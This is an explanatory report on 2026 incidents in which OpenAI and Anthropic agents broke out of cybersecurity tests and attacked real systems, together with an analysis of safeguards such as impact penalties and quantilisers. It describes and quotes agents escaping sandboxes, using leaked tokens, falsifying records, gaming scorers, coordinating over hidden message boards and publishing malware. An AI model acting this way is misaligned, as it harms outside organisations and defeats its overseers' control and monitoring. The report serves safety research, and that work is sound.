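In this example, which uses invented numbers, an agent has a task it cannot complete by the permitted method. A pass is worth 1 point. If the agent stops or keeps trying by the permitted method, it scores 0. If it goes out of bounds, it has a 2% chance of passing and does 5 units of harm to outsiders whether or not it passes. The agent gives each unit of harm a weight *w*, so the value of an action is its chance of a pass minus *w* times the harm.

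| Action | Chance of a pass | Harm | Value if *w* = 0 | Value if *w* = 0.001 | Value if *w* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep trying honestly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go out of bounds | 2% | 5 | 0.02 | 0.015 | −0.03 |

An agent that maximises only its score gives harm no weight, so it will go out of bounds for a 2% chance of passing when the alternatives offer no chance. If it can try again after each failure, it will need an average of 50 attempts to pass once and will do an average of 250 units of harm in the process.

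The agent stops when 5*w* exceeds 0.02, that is, when *w* exceeds 0.004. At *w* = 0.004, it treats one pass as worth 250 units of harm. A very small concern for outsiders is therefore enough to stop it, and an agent that still goes ahead must either give outsiders almost no weight or misjudge the odds or the harm.

The threshold rises with the agent's abilities. If the agent gets better at breaking in and its chance of a pass rises from 2% to 20%, it stops only when *w* exceeds 0.04, which is ten times as much concern as before. The threshold rises by the same amount if the chance stays at 2% but the agent expects to do half a unit of harm instead of five.

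Suppose an agent can earn partial credit by stopping and reporting that it is stuck. If the credit is more than 0.02, even an agent that gives harm no weight will stop. If the credit is 0.01, the agent stops once *w* exceeds 0.002, half the earlier figure. Partial credit doesn't require anyone to measure the harm, but it also rewards giving up on tasks that are hard yet possible. With a credit of 0.03, an agent that maximises only its score will abandon any task on which it estimates less than a 3% chance of honest success. Stopping an agent with a 20% chance of passing by going out of bounds would take a credit above 0.2, and the agent would then abandon many more tasks. Giving the credit only for impossible tasks would solve this, but ExploitGym's developers could not reliably tell in advance which tasks those were.

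### Penalties for impact

Weighting harm, as *w* does, requires somebody to list the possible harms and put a number on each. An impact penalty is meant to avoid the need for a list by lowering the agent's score for changing the world in general. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot that left every omitted attribute unchanged could do no hidden damage, and any gain in its score would be a real gain. But the system in the table above would then be stuck at the start, because it can raise revenue and engagement only by using resources that diversity and well-being take up, so it would never reach the midpoint, where welfare is highest.

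A more flexible penalty lets the agent change things when the task is worth it. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break some eggs. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract from the agent's reward a penalty proportional to the difference between the current state of the world and a baseline. With the right penalty, the agent loses more reward by breaking the vase than it gains from the shorter route, but it still gains reward overall by making the omelette.

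If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before it reaches a hungry customer, because eating it would be irreversible. If the baseline is the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, including the later effects of both choices.

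The penalty also depends on how the difference from the baseline is measured. A simple measure checks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, but it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. An alternative, relative reachability, averages how much harder the action has made it to reach each possible state of the world. Pushing a box into a corner rules out more states than pushing it along a corridor, so the agent gets a larger penalty for it.

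Attainable utility preservation replaces the list of states with a list of other goals. For each goal, the designer calculates how much an action would change the agent's ability to pursue it, compared with doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of these changes. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that an agent that can still pursue many arbitrary goals can probably still pursue the correct one, which the designers may have failed to write down. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that randomly generated goals were enough to produce cautious but effective behaviour in small simulated worlds.

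The relative reachability penalty counts only lost options, but in a case like the July intrusion, a stolen password mostly gives an agent new ones. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses, so it also discourages an agent from collecting access that would be useful for many goals.

However, the penalty requires calculating how well the agent could pursue each goal after each action. That is possible in a grid of a few squares, but an agent on the internet has far too many possible actions and consequences. Somebody also has to set the penalty's size, and the agent will ignore it if it is too small or do nothing if it is too large.

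Another objection is that people often care more about whether they allowed a change than about how large it is. An ExploitGym agent had permission to break into its target, which is a large change, but not to send a single request to Hugging Face's servers with someone else's password. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore tests agents against a list of authorised changes. It covers 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model made an unauthorised change, such as replying to the wrong email or commenting on a related ticket.

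The same was true of 12.8% of the runs that counted as successful. That figure includes ambiguous requests, where the right response was to ask a question and there was no goal to reach. On clear requests, it was 4.1%. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both had success rates of about 88%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%, a difference that the success rate alone would not have revealed. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it "harmful success" when a coding agent finishes a task but causes damage along the way, and warns that apparent success may keep users from noticing the damage.

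Few tests of impact penalties on language-model agents appear to have been published. The most direct is in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which adapts attainable utility preservation so that it no longer needs the difficult calculation. Several smaller models score each action the main model proposes, and the penalty is the gap between those scores and the scores for a cautious default action. The penalty's weight rises after a violation and falls after a clean step. In a text-based adventure game, one setting reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the reward.

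The method controls an average rate over many steps. Overman and Bayati say it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. It also needs a default action known to be safe and a person or system to notice each violation. OpenAI took nine days to link the Hugging Face intrusion to its agents, so a penalty that rose only after a known violation would have come too late.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) applies a related idea to irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or sending a payment. It describes a filter to limit the probability that an agent ever takes such an action during a task, and tests it with three open-weight language models. The filter requires a way to identify which actions are irreversible, so part of the problem of listing harms remains.

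Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of the small simulated worlds that researchers had used to study side effects. In the box-pushing world, four models scored between about 6 and 10 points more on the visible reward than on a hidden score that also reflected safety. Çağatan and Zhao attach little significance to this gap, which was larger in some of the other worlds. When they trained smaller models on the visible reward in several of the other worlds, the gap widened. They tried several remedies, including prompts that encouraged exploration, but none closed the gap. They did not report testing an impact penalty.

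### Quantilisers and satisficers

Another approach is to make the agent pursue its score less hard. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser for this purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a set of actions that people consider acceptable, usually a record of how people do the task. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction, *q*. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the main guarantee that a quantiliser takes any action at most 1/*q* times as often as it occurs in the record. With *q* = 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as common.

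Suppose one person in 10,000 would go out of bounds when stuck on the impossible task. This is the only action with any chance of a pass, so it ranks first. A maximiser takes it every time, while a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 takes it on average once in 1,000 runs. The average harm per run is therefore 5 units for the maximiser and 0.005 for the quantiliser.

This protection weakens when many agents are running. Among 10,000 such agents, about ten would still go out of bounds, and those ten might be enough to cause serious trouble if they could share what they found. An agent that makes a fresh choice at every step can also drift much further from ordinary behaviour. With *q* = 0.1, three consecutive choices can make a particular sequence of actions up to 1,000 times as common as in the original record.

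Quantilisation's guarantee also does little if the record comes from agents that regularly go out of bounds. Carey adds that the guarantee requires an upper limit on the unstated benefits of an action. Without one, a few actions with enormous hidden benefits could make the average look acceptable even if others did enormous hidden harm.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simple control tasks and games in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot that scored points for leaning forward learned to fall over. Quantilisers did better than maximisers in all three, but a system that imitated the people who provided the examples did somewhat better than the quantilisers in two. A quantiliser clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, even though Carey's theory gave it no guarantee there.

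None of those systems was a language model, and in a newsletter discussion, the research organisation Forethought describes how to train a quantiliser as an open problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting how hard an agent optimises is probably not worthwhile, because it also limits the agent's ability to plan and act on legitimate tasks.

The same paper gives a more hopeful assessment of limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent. If a step earns credit only for its near-term results and a supervisor's approval, the agent has less incentive to learn a long plan whose reward comes at the end. The paper cites 2025 experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this approach prevented language-model agents from learning multi-step reward hacks.

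A satisficer looks for a result that is good enough instead of the best one. This removes the pressure in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to keep improving a score that has already reached its target. Satisficing may not help when the task is impossible. In the worked example, if the agent accepts any action with at least a 1% chance of a pass, only going out of bounds qualifies. If the threshold is 0%, all three actions qualify, and the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer stopping.

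Some researchers want to go further and give up maximisation altogether. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that quantilisers still rely on a score that might be wrong, and that researchers should explore agents with no such score. Such an agent would still need a rule about which ways of reaching a target are acceptable.

### Uncertainty about the objective

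The last proposal is to build agents that treat their score as incomplete evidence of what people want. Suppose the agent in the worked example cares about what people want but isn't sure whether they mind harm to outsiders. It thinks there is a probability *p* that each unit of harm cancels out a whole pass, and a probability 1 − *p* that the harm doesn't matter. Going out of bounds is then worth 0.02 − 5*p*, which is negative when *p* is above 0.004, so a 1% suspicion that the harm matters is enough to make the agent stop.

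Such an agent may also have a reason to let people switch it off, because their decision is evidence of what they want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) places research on this "off-switch game" among attempts to make AI systems value shutdown as people do, or at least not mind it. The paper compares an AI system's objective to a contract, since neither can spell out everything the people involved intend.

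*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a simpler way of handling uncertainty to language models. A program choosing the best of many answers subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unfamiliar, because the score is least reliable for such answers. This would help in the three-answer example if the program recognised the rare third answer as unusual. However, the method chooses among finished answers, while an agent would have to apply the same caution to actions whose effects it has not yet seen.

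Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave it to the person to deal with the uncertainty, by replacing the score or switching the robot off at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, since it might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain. If the robot wastes nothing, the person can do better by always scoring the attributes that matter most at the time. In the recommendation table, revenue and engagement are scarce at first, so the person should score them. Past the midpoint, diversity and well-being are scarcer, and the person should already have changed the score or stopped the system.

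This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not interfere with their ability to change its score. The July agents met neither condition, since they spread within hours and some tried to falsify their own records.

The agents in July generally knew that they were outside their scope, so uncertainty about the rules was not the main problem either. An agent that is unsure what people want will hold back only if people's wishes affect its choices.

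## How training makes agents persist past limits

The July runs were tests, and their scores did not change the model. The agents' tendency to carry on past their limits therefore existed before the tests began, and most likely came from reinforcement learning. After the intrusion, OpenAI searched the research model's training runs for an explanation and found agents that had broken limits to finish ordinary tasks. Some of them had received a reward for doing so.

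### What happens when a task is blocked

The loop that OpenAI describes starts with a fault in a task, such as a missing file or a broken tool, that stops the agent from finishing by the permitted method. The agent searches its environment for another way and occasionally finds one that works but is out of bounds. If the scorer checks only the result, the agent gets its reward. Training then strengthens everything the agent did on the way, including the search, so the next agent with a blocked task is a little more likely to do the same.

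Blocked tasks can influence training out of proportion to their number. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes a batch of attempts at one task, and training compares each score with the batch average. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task whose file is missing. Ninety-nine are honest and score 0, while one exceeds its permitted limits, gets the file and scores 1. That attempt is 0.99 above the average of 0.01, so training pushes the model strongly towards repeating it. Each honest attempt is 0.01 below the average, so training pushes the model slightly away from honest work.

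The problem comes from tasks that are blocked but have a loophole, because only attempts that break the rules can score. If no agent had found a way around the block, all 100 would have scored 0 and the task would have had no effect on training. If the file had been there, many attempts that followed the rules would also have scored 1, so breaking them would have brought little or no advantage.

Rare behaviour can quickly become common in this way. If the odds of an attempt going out of bounds start at 1 to 99, or 1% of attempts, and each round of training multiplies those odds by 1.5, the share reaches about 37% after ten rounds and 97% after twenty. Real training is less regular, since most tasks aren't blocked and other rewards may favour staying within limits.

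The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, quotes a broader rule from Yudkowsky, that any reward from an imperfect evaluator is "maxed out by targeting the evaluator's mistakes". The rule is too strong for a task with a pass mark, where an honest pass scores as much as a dishonest one. Training also strengthens only what agents try, so a loophole that no agent finds does no harm. The rule fits best when honest passes are rare and agents make many attempts.

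### Missing files in May 2026

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet, and its instructions referred to several files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so it couldn't open them. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent reasoned for a long time and then tried to reach the internet through the package repository, one of the few tools it had. The attempt failed, but it left a file in the repository.

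Four days later, an agent in another run needed a protein database file that it couldn't get. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note in the repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In its chain of thought, which OpenAI quotes, the agent called success unlikely.

On 13 May, two months before the intrusion, a third agent needed the same protein file. Its experiment did allow some internet access, through a controlled service. After several kinds of search failed, the agent guessed that the task's data came from Hugging Face and searched there with an access token that one of the site's users had accidentally made public.

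Other agents found the notes the same day and began adding their own. OpenAI had given all of them the same login to the repository so that they could install software, so they didn't have to break into anything. By 26 May, agents had reached the open internet through the repository, partly by using information in the notes. On 26 May, agents that were allowed internet access found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. One of these agents then set up a relay there to pass on web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity is connected to the July intrusion.

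OpenAI attributes the July intrusion, which it calls an "outlier scenario", to impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time and messages from other agents. The scale was unusual, but all three were present in training by the end of May, on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking, so the behaviour should not be attributed to a test that asked for hacking.

The May events illustrate the start of the loop better than its end. The spreadsheet agent's attempt to get online failed, and OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the agents looking for the protein file earned a reward.

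### Two shortcuts that earned a reward

OpenAI gives two other examples from training in which the agent did receive the reward. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a flaw in this set-up that gave it access to the hidden copy, and it submitted an exact duplicate, which the scorer accepted.

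The agent briefly wondered whether exfiltrating the package was allowed. OpenAI's summary quotes its chain of thought: "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which normally means that no scorer marks the reasoning itself. But a reward for the final answer can still strengthen the reasoning that led to it, and here that would include the agent's decision to dismiss its doubt.

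In the other example, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with an "updated" time of a particular minute in April 2025. The page had no control for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser ran with full administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time from there. It too received a positive reward.

The second case is harder to condemn. The agent was told to produce a result but given no permitted way to do so, the machine was a practice environment, and nobody outside was affected. Some employers would praise a technician who solved a problem like that. OpenAI acknowledges that the boundary is hard to draw during training, because people often want a capable agent to find hidden shortcuts. An agent trained on such cases learns to look for administrator rights when a control is missing, which is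 dangerous on a machine that belongs to someone else.

OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but it says that unstable infrastructure, small configuration errors and the size of its training runs make it hard to ensure that every task has an intended solution.

### A rise in probing during training

Individual cases can't show that rewards of this kind changed the model, so OpenAI relies on a chart of how often agents probed their surroundings out of bounds during part of one training run that contributed to the research model. The rate rose, although OpenAI gives no figure for the increase in the text. Agents probed especially often when tools or internet access they expected were missing or not working. According to OpenAI's summary, the main forms of probing were searching for hidden files or evaluation code, inspecting network and system settings, and testing the limits of the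 tools provided. OpenAI says training reinforced this behaviour, which "may have contributed" to what the model did in July.

The chart comes from OpenAI's own retrospective review, which used its latest monitoring methods to examine chains of thought, actions and final outputs from millions of past attempts. OpenAI had improved the monitors' recall, the share of real cases they catch, for the kinds of behaviour seen in July. Higher recall means more cases found overall, but that alone would not produce a rise if OpenAI used the same monitors throughout the run.

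Something other than the rewards could explain the increase in probing. A model usually becomes more capable during training and may work longer on each task, which gives it more opportunities to probe. It may also begin to describe its actions in ways that a monitor recognises more easily. A better test would be to repeat the run with the loopholes closed and check whether probing still rose. OpenAI reports no such comparison, so its evidence is consistent with the rewards causing the increase but does not establish that they did.

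A second pair of curves, from the same kind of review, shows that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, while the more serious kind, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply. This is some reassurance about the method, because both curves should have risen if the monitors had simply become better at finding everything later in the run.

Nobody outside OpenAI has checked these findings. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate training and did not see the company's report before publication. The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that the technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. The summary for general readers includes a number of excerpts, but few come from training.

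The review gives some support to an argument thezvi made in July, before OpenAI had published any of it. He wrote that better sandboxes would not be enough because the fault lay in the training process, and that nobody yet knew how to fix it. The examples from May bear out the first part, since stronger isolation would have kept those agents off the internet but would not have stopped them from learning to look for a way out.

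### Tasks that no model had solved

If blocked tasks led agents to look for other routes, the agents that went furthest in July should have had the hardest tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any of its models, despite many attempts. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

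| | Unsolved tasks | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the benchmark | 198 | 700 |
| Share of the tasks discussed | 93% | 7% |
| Average share per task | 0.47% | 0.01% |

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. Rounding in the 93% figure alone leaves a range of roughly 44 to 51. Because there were only 198 unsolved tasks, the board can't have covered more than about 213 different tasks, including at most about 15 of the 700 solved ones.

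Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes from the report that agents decided some tasks might be impossible and that this seems to have motivated them to cheat. The ratio fits that account, but part of it may simply come from extra running time. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while one that hasn't solved it keeps running and has more time to come across the board. The figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the extra time and how much from the agent's belief that it had no honest way to pass.

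Unsolved tasks are also not necessarily impossible. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a post by abstatisticalconsulting, cites an email in which the benchmark's developers estimated that 60 to 70% of the tasks are solvable, which means they think 30 to 40% are impossible. Wijk and colleagues link to that post, so the figure in their report is probably the same estimate.

The two sets of numbers are hard to reconcile. If 30 to 40% of 898 tasks were impossible, about 269 to 359 should have no correct answer on record, but OpenAI counts only 198. About 71 to 161 supposedly impossible tasks have therefore apparently been solved.

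The developers may have been too pessimistic, as it is hard to prove that nobody can exploit a flaw. Or some of the recorded solutions may have been improper, since OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag and would have counted an agent as successful even if it got the flag some other way. The size of the benchmark doesn't explain the gap, because abstatisticalconsulting gives the total as 869 tasks, and 30% of that is still about 261.

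The security settings do not explain the gap either. The developers' estimate applies to the standard version of the test, in which the target programs run with their normal defences switched off. abstatisticalconsulting points out that OpenAI may have run a harder version with the defences on, which would make more tasks impossible and widen the gap.

If improper solutions are part of the answer, some of the 700 "solved" tasks were impossible by the permitted method. OpenAI would then be comparing tasks on which no model had got a flag by any method with tasks on which some model had, possibly by cheating.

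### Reasoning effort and repeated tries

OpenAI gave some agents in the test far larger reasoning budgets than it offers customers, to find the limits of what the models could do. Agents that used more reasoning were more likely to take part in the message board. OpenAI shows this in a chart but gives no numbers in the text. In its summary, OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to agents that used an "incredibly large amount" of reasoning.

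If every agent has the same small chance of discovering the board in each hour of work, agents that run for three days will join more often than agents that run for three hours, even if their behaviour doesn't change over time. OpenAI suggests that behaviour did change, saying that agents "often turned to more out-of-bounds methods" the longer they worked. To tell whether longer runs change behaviour or only give agents more time to find the board, researchers would need the rate of new out-of-bounds actions per hour for agents that had been running for different lengths of time.

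PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main message board, may be an example of such a change. Wijk and colleagues report that after discovering it could write to the repository, it first tested whether this could help it cheat. About seven hours after the discovery, it used its write access to ask other agents for help.

OpenAI wants its models to persist because difficult work often requires it. In July the agents "rarely 'gave up'" on an ExploitGym task. When a scorer gives no points for honestly reporting failure, an agent loses nothing by continuing until its budget runs out. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping.

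Persistence matters because even a very unlikely route will probably work if an agent tries it often enough. If each independent try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one of *n* tries works is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

An engineer who tested this sandbox 100 times would probably see it hold every time. But if several thousand agents each tried once, at least one would almost certainly get out, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. The same arithmetic applies to training. A loophole that works once in a million tries has a 95% chance of turning up at least once in three million. The reward can then make it more common.

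However, the tries are not independent, which can make the result higher or lower. Suppose one sandbox in 1,000 has a hole that always works and the other 999 have none. A single try in a randomly chosen sandbox has a 0.1% chance of success, and so do 5,000 tries in that same sandbox, because repeated tries don't help if it has no hole. Copies of one model also tend to use the same approaches, so 5,000 tries may include only a few dozen different ones.

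On the other hand, an agent can learn from its failures and do better on later tries, and when agents share a working method, as they did in July, only one of them needs to find it. The calculation is best taken as a reason not to rely on a barrier just because it has survived a modest number of attempts.

### From collaboration tools to message boards

Training may also help explain why agents that were meant to work alone cooperated so readily. OpenAI trains some models to divide work among several agents with an official collaboration tool, and it believes the habit spread to settings where the tool was switched off. An agent would write a note in a shared system, often to aid its own memory or to test how the system worked. Another agent would find the note, infer that it was not alone and reply. This happened rarely, but training reinforced it when it did.

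In this case, training strengthened something the company wanted, and the agents applied it where nobody had intended. They also seem to have carried over a willingness to take direction. In July, one agent paused before running unauthorised code at Hugging Face and wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a deadline of six minutes, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. OpenAI concludes that its agents don't judge carefully enough whom they collaborate with.

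Wijk and colleagues noticed another habit that may come from training. Agents that tried to falsify their records described their plans openly in their chains of thought, where a scorer with the full transcript could have read them. The investigators aren't sure why, but one of their suggestions is that the models had learned during training that scorers don't look at the reasoning. If so, a different training method could remove the openness that made the July agents easy to study.

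### Whether cheating leads to wider misconduct

So far the behaviour has spread fairly narrowly, from looking for a missing file in one environment to looking for a way past the scorer in another. More worryingly, a model that learns to cheat may also become worse in ways unrelated to cheating.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a pretrained language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, in one version by training it on documents describing these methods. They then applied reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, which they chose because the tasks were vulnerable to this kind of cheating.

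The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do badly on tests of quite different behaviour. When the researchers asked about its goals, around half its responses contained reasoning in which it planned to hide its real aims behind a harmless answer. When they gave it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Nobody had trained it to do either. Safety training on ordinary chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but much of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

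In one variation, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. The misconduct therefore seems to have come from something like a readiness to do what the model understood to be wrong, rather than from learning the cheating technique.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but its percentages are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and picked tasks on which cheating would work. If a company found and repaired most of its faulty tasks, its model would have fewer chances to learn to cheat.

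If the result carries over, forbidding a shortcut without preventing it may make matters worse, because a model that takes the shortcut anyway is rewarded for knowingly breaking a rule. The agent that copied the software library had at least considered whether copying it was allowed.

The July agents only partly resembled Anthropic's model. They knowingly broke rules and planned deception, but almost entirely against automated graders, as OpenAI also found. A narrower habit of chasing the score would produce the same pattern. Unrelated tests like Anthropic's would be the obvious way to check, but outside researchers can't run them on the research model because it has been deactivated.

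The agents' writing shows how much attention they paid to grading. OpenAI calls their preoccupation with the imagined second check "metagaming", meaning explicit reasoning about how training or a test works to get more reward. A model whose only goal was to complete the task would have had little reason to think about grading once it believed the task was impossible. This supports Alexander's suggestion that training on task success can instil goals related to success.

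However, OpenAI also describes agents that stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and collected access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. One of them wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." This looks more like a habit of acquiring whatever has been useful before than the pursuit of a score, and a scorer that caught every false pass might not remove it.

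## Other cases in which agents acted on real systems

Investigators could not rerun the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still had the models involved in its own incidents. It replayed parts of the records with altered evidence to see what would have made them stop, and the results led it to revise its first account of what the agents had believed.

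How to prevent these intrusions depends partly on what the agent believes. An agent that mistakes a stranger's server for a practice target may stop once it has better information, but one that carries on despite knowing whose server it is needs some other restraint. For several incidents, nobody has published enough to tell whether the agent knew.

### Anthropic's search of its old tests

Two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, covers 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into real systems, affecting three organisations in total.

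In August, while preparing records for METR, Anthropic came across a set of runs that its search had missed. One run, from January 2026, contained a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September. It then searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other work and found no other case as serious.

All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of data. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied them. According to their instructions, the agents had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were in scope. As in OpenAI's test, the agents ran without product safeguards, although they had received Anthropic's usual safety training.

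In each run, one agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### An agent that tried to give up

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving the machine a network address that another machine was using. It recognised that it could no longer complete the task and entered a command to end the run, but the command didn't work because Anthropic had set up the test software incorrectly. The agent tried to give up seven more times before the run ended.

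The agent also kept looking for the flag. It found an outside party's machine, used a password stored there to become an administrator, and collected more credentials. It changed the system's settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. The run stopped only when the agent had used up its budget.

The agent described its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning steps. In about 1% of the steps, it considered that the machines might belong to someone else, and at one point it wrote that they were probably not part of its challenge. It never asked whether it had permission to attack them. Anthropic considers this the least worrying of the four incidents, mainly because the agent tried to stop. A working exit might have prevented the incident.

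### An agent that tested whether the internet was real

An unreleased research model at Anthropic also lost its target when the test automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. The agent searched for it and reached the public internet. It then used about 50,000 tokens to check whether this internet was real.

The security certificates were genuine, which suggested that the agent was on the real internet, but some replies came back implausibly fast. The agent concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It scanned about 9,000 targets and decided that neighbouring machines were there for other contestants. It broke into one company's system, downloaded files and installed a program to control the machine remotely. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

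In July, Anthropic treated this ending as a hopeful sign because only the newest of the three models had stopped on its own. Anthropic's later experiments suggest that this was more likely luck. When it restarted the model from the point where the model had recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

If the agent had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 50% chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But it could continue indefinitely if it tends to make the same decision each time. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

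Two other experiments suggest that the agent gave some weight to whether its targets were real, but more to finishing the task. When Anthropic gave it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the machines in question, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated. When Anthropic told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Later, after debating whether the internet was real, it accepted the same offer within ten turns only 40% of the time. Offering the option to stop therefore seems to work best before the agent has found another way to continue.

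### An agent that knew the company was real

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs of the same exercise. The fictional company in the exercise had almost the same name as a real company with a website. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent took about 1,800 actions against its intended target without finding the flag. It then searched more widely, found the real company and broke in.

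Across the four runs, the agents took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In the run that Anthropic studied, the agent downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. In July, Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found.

The agent wrote openly that it was dealing with a real website and real users, but it wrongly thought it had permission. The company had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network, so the agent assumed it must be part of the exercise. When Anthropic paused the run at various points and asked whether the agent had authorisation, the agent said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, the agent admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

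Anthropic also asked the agent what it thought the system was. On average, it gave a 47% probability that the system belonged to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers, and 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. Yet it made almost no attempt to check whether it was attacking an uninvolved company.

To find out what would have stopped it, Anthropic inserted different pieces of information and let the agent continue.

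| Information added | Continuations that engaged the real site | Continuations that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, since the agent already knew it was, but telling the agent that it had no permission made a large difference. The July agents at Hugging Face were different because they generally knew that they were outside their scope.

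### An agent that explained the evidence away

It is harder to tell what Claude Mythos 5 believed. A document in its exercise said that a user at the fictional company would install a particular package from PyPI, the public site that supplies most software written in Python. No such package existed, so the agent set out to publish a malicious one under that name and wait for its target to install it. Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution, but they did not intend the agent to use the real PyPI.

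The agent needed an email address to publish on PyPI, and it first tried to get a phone number so that it could register one. It looked for free numbers, then for cryptocurrency and payment credentials to buy a number. It eventually found an email service that PyPI accepted, and it published the package after about 1,400 actions.

PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then it had run on 15 outside systems. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies checking new software for malware. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter that company's live database. The agent was preparing another malicious package when the run timed out.

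Early in the run, the agent wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was in 2026. In July, Anthropic accepted that the agent had believed this and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

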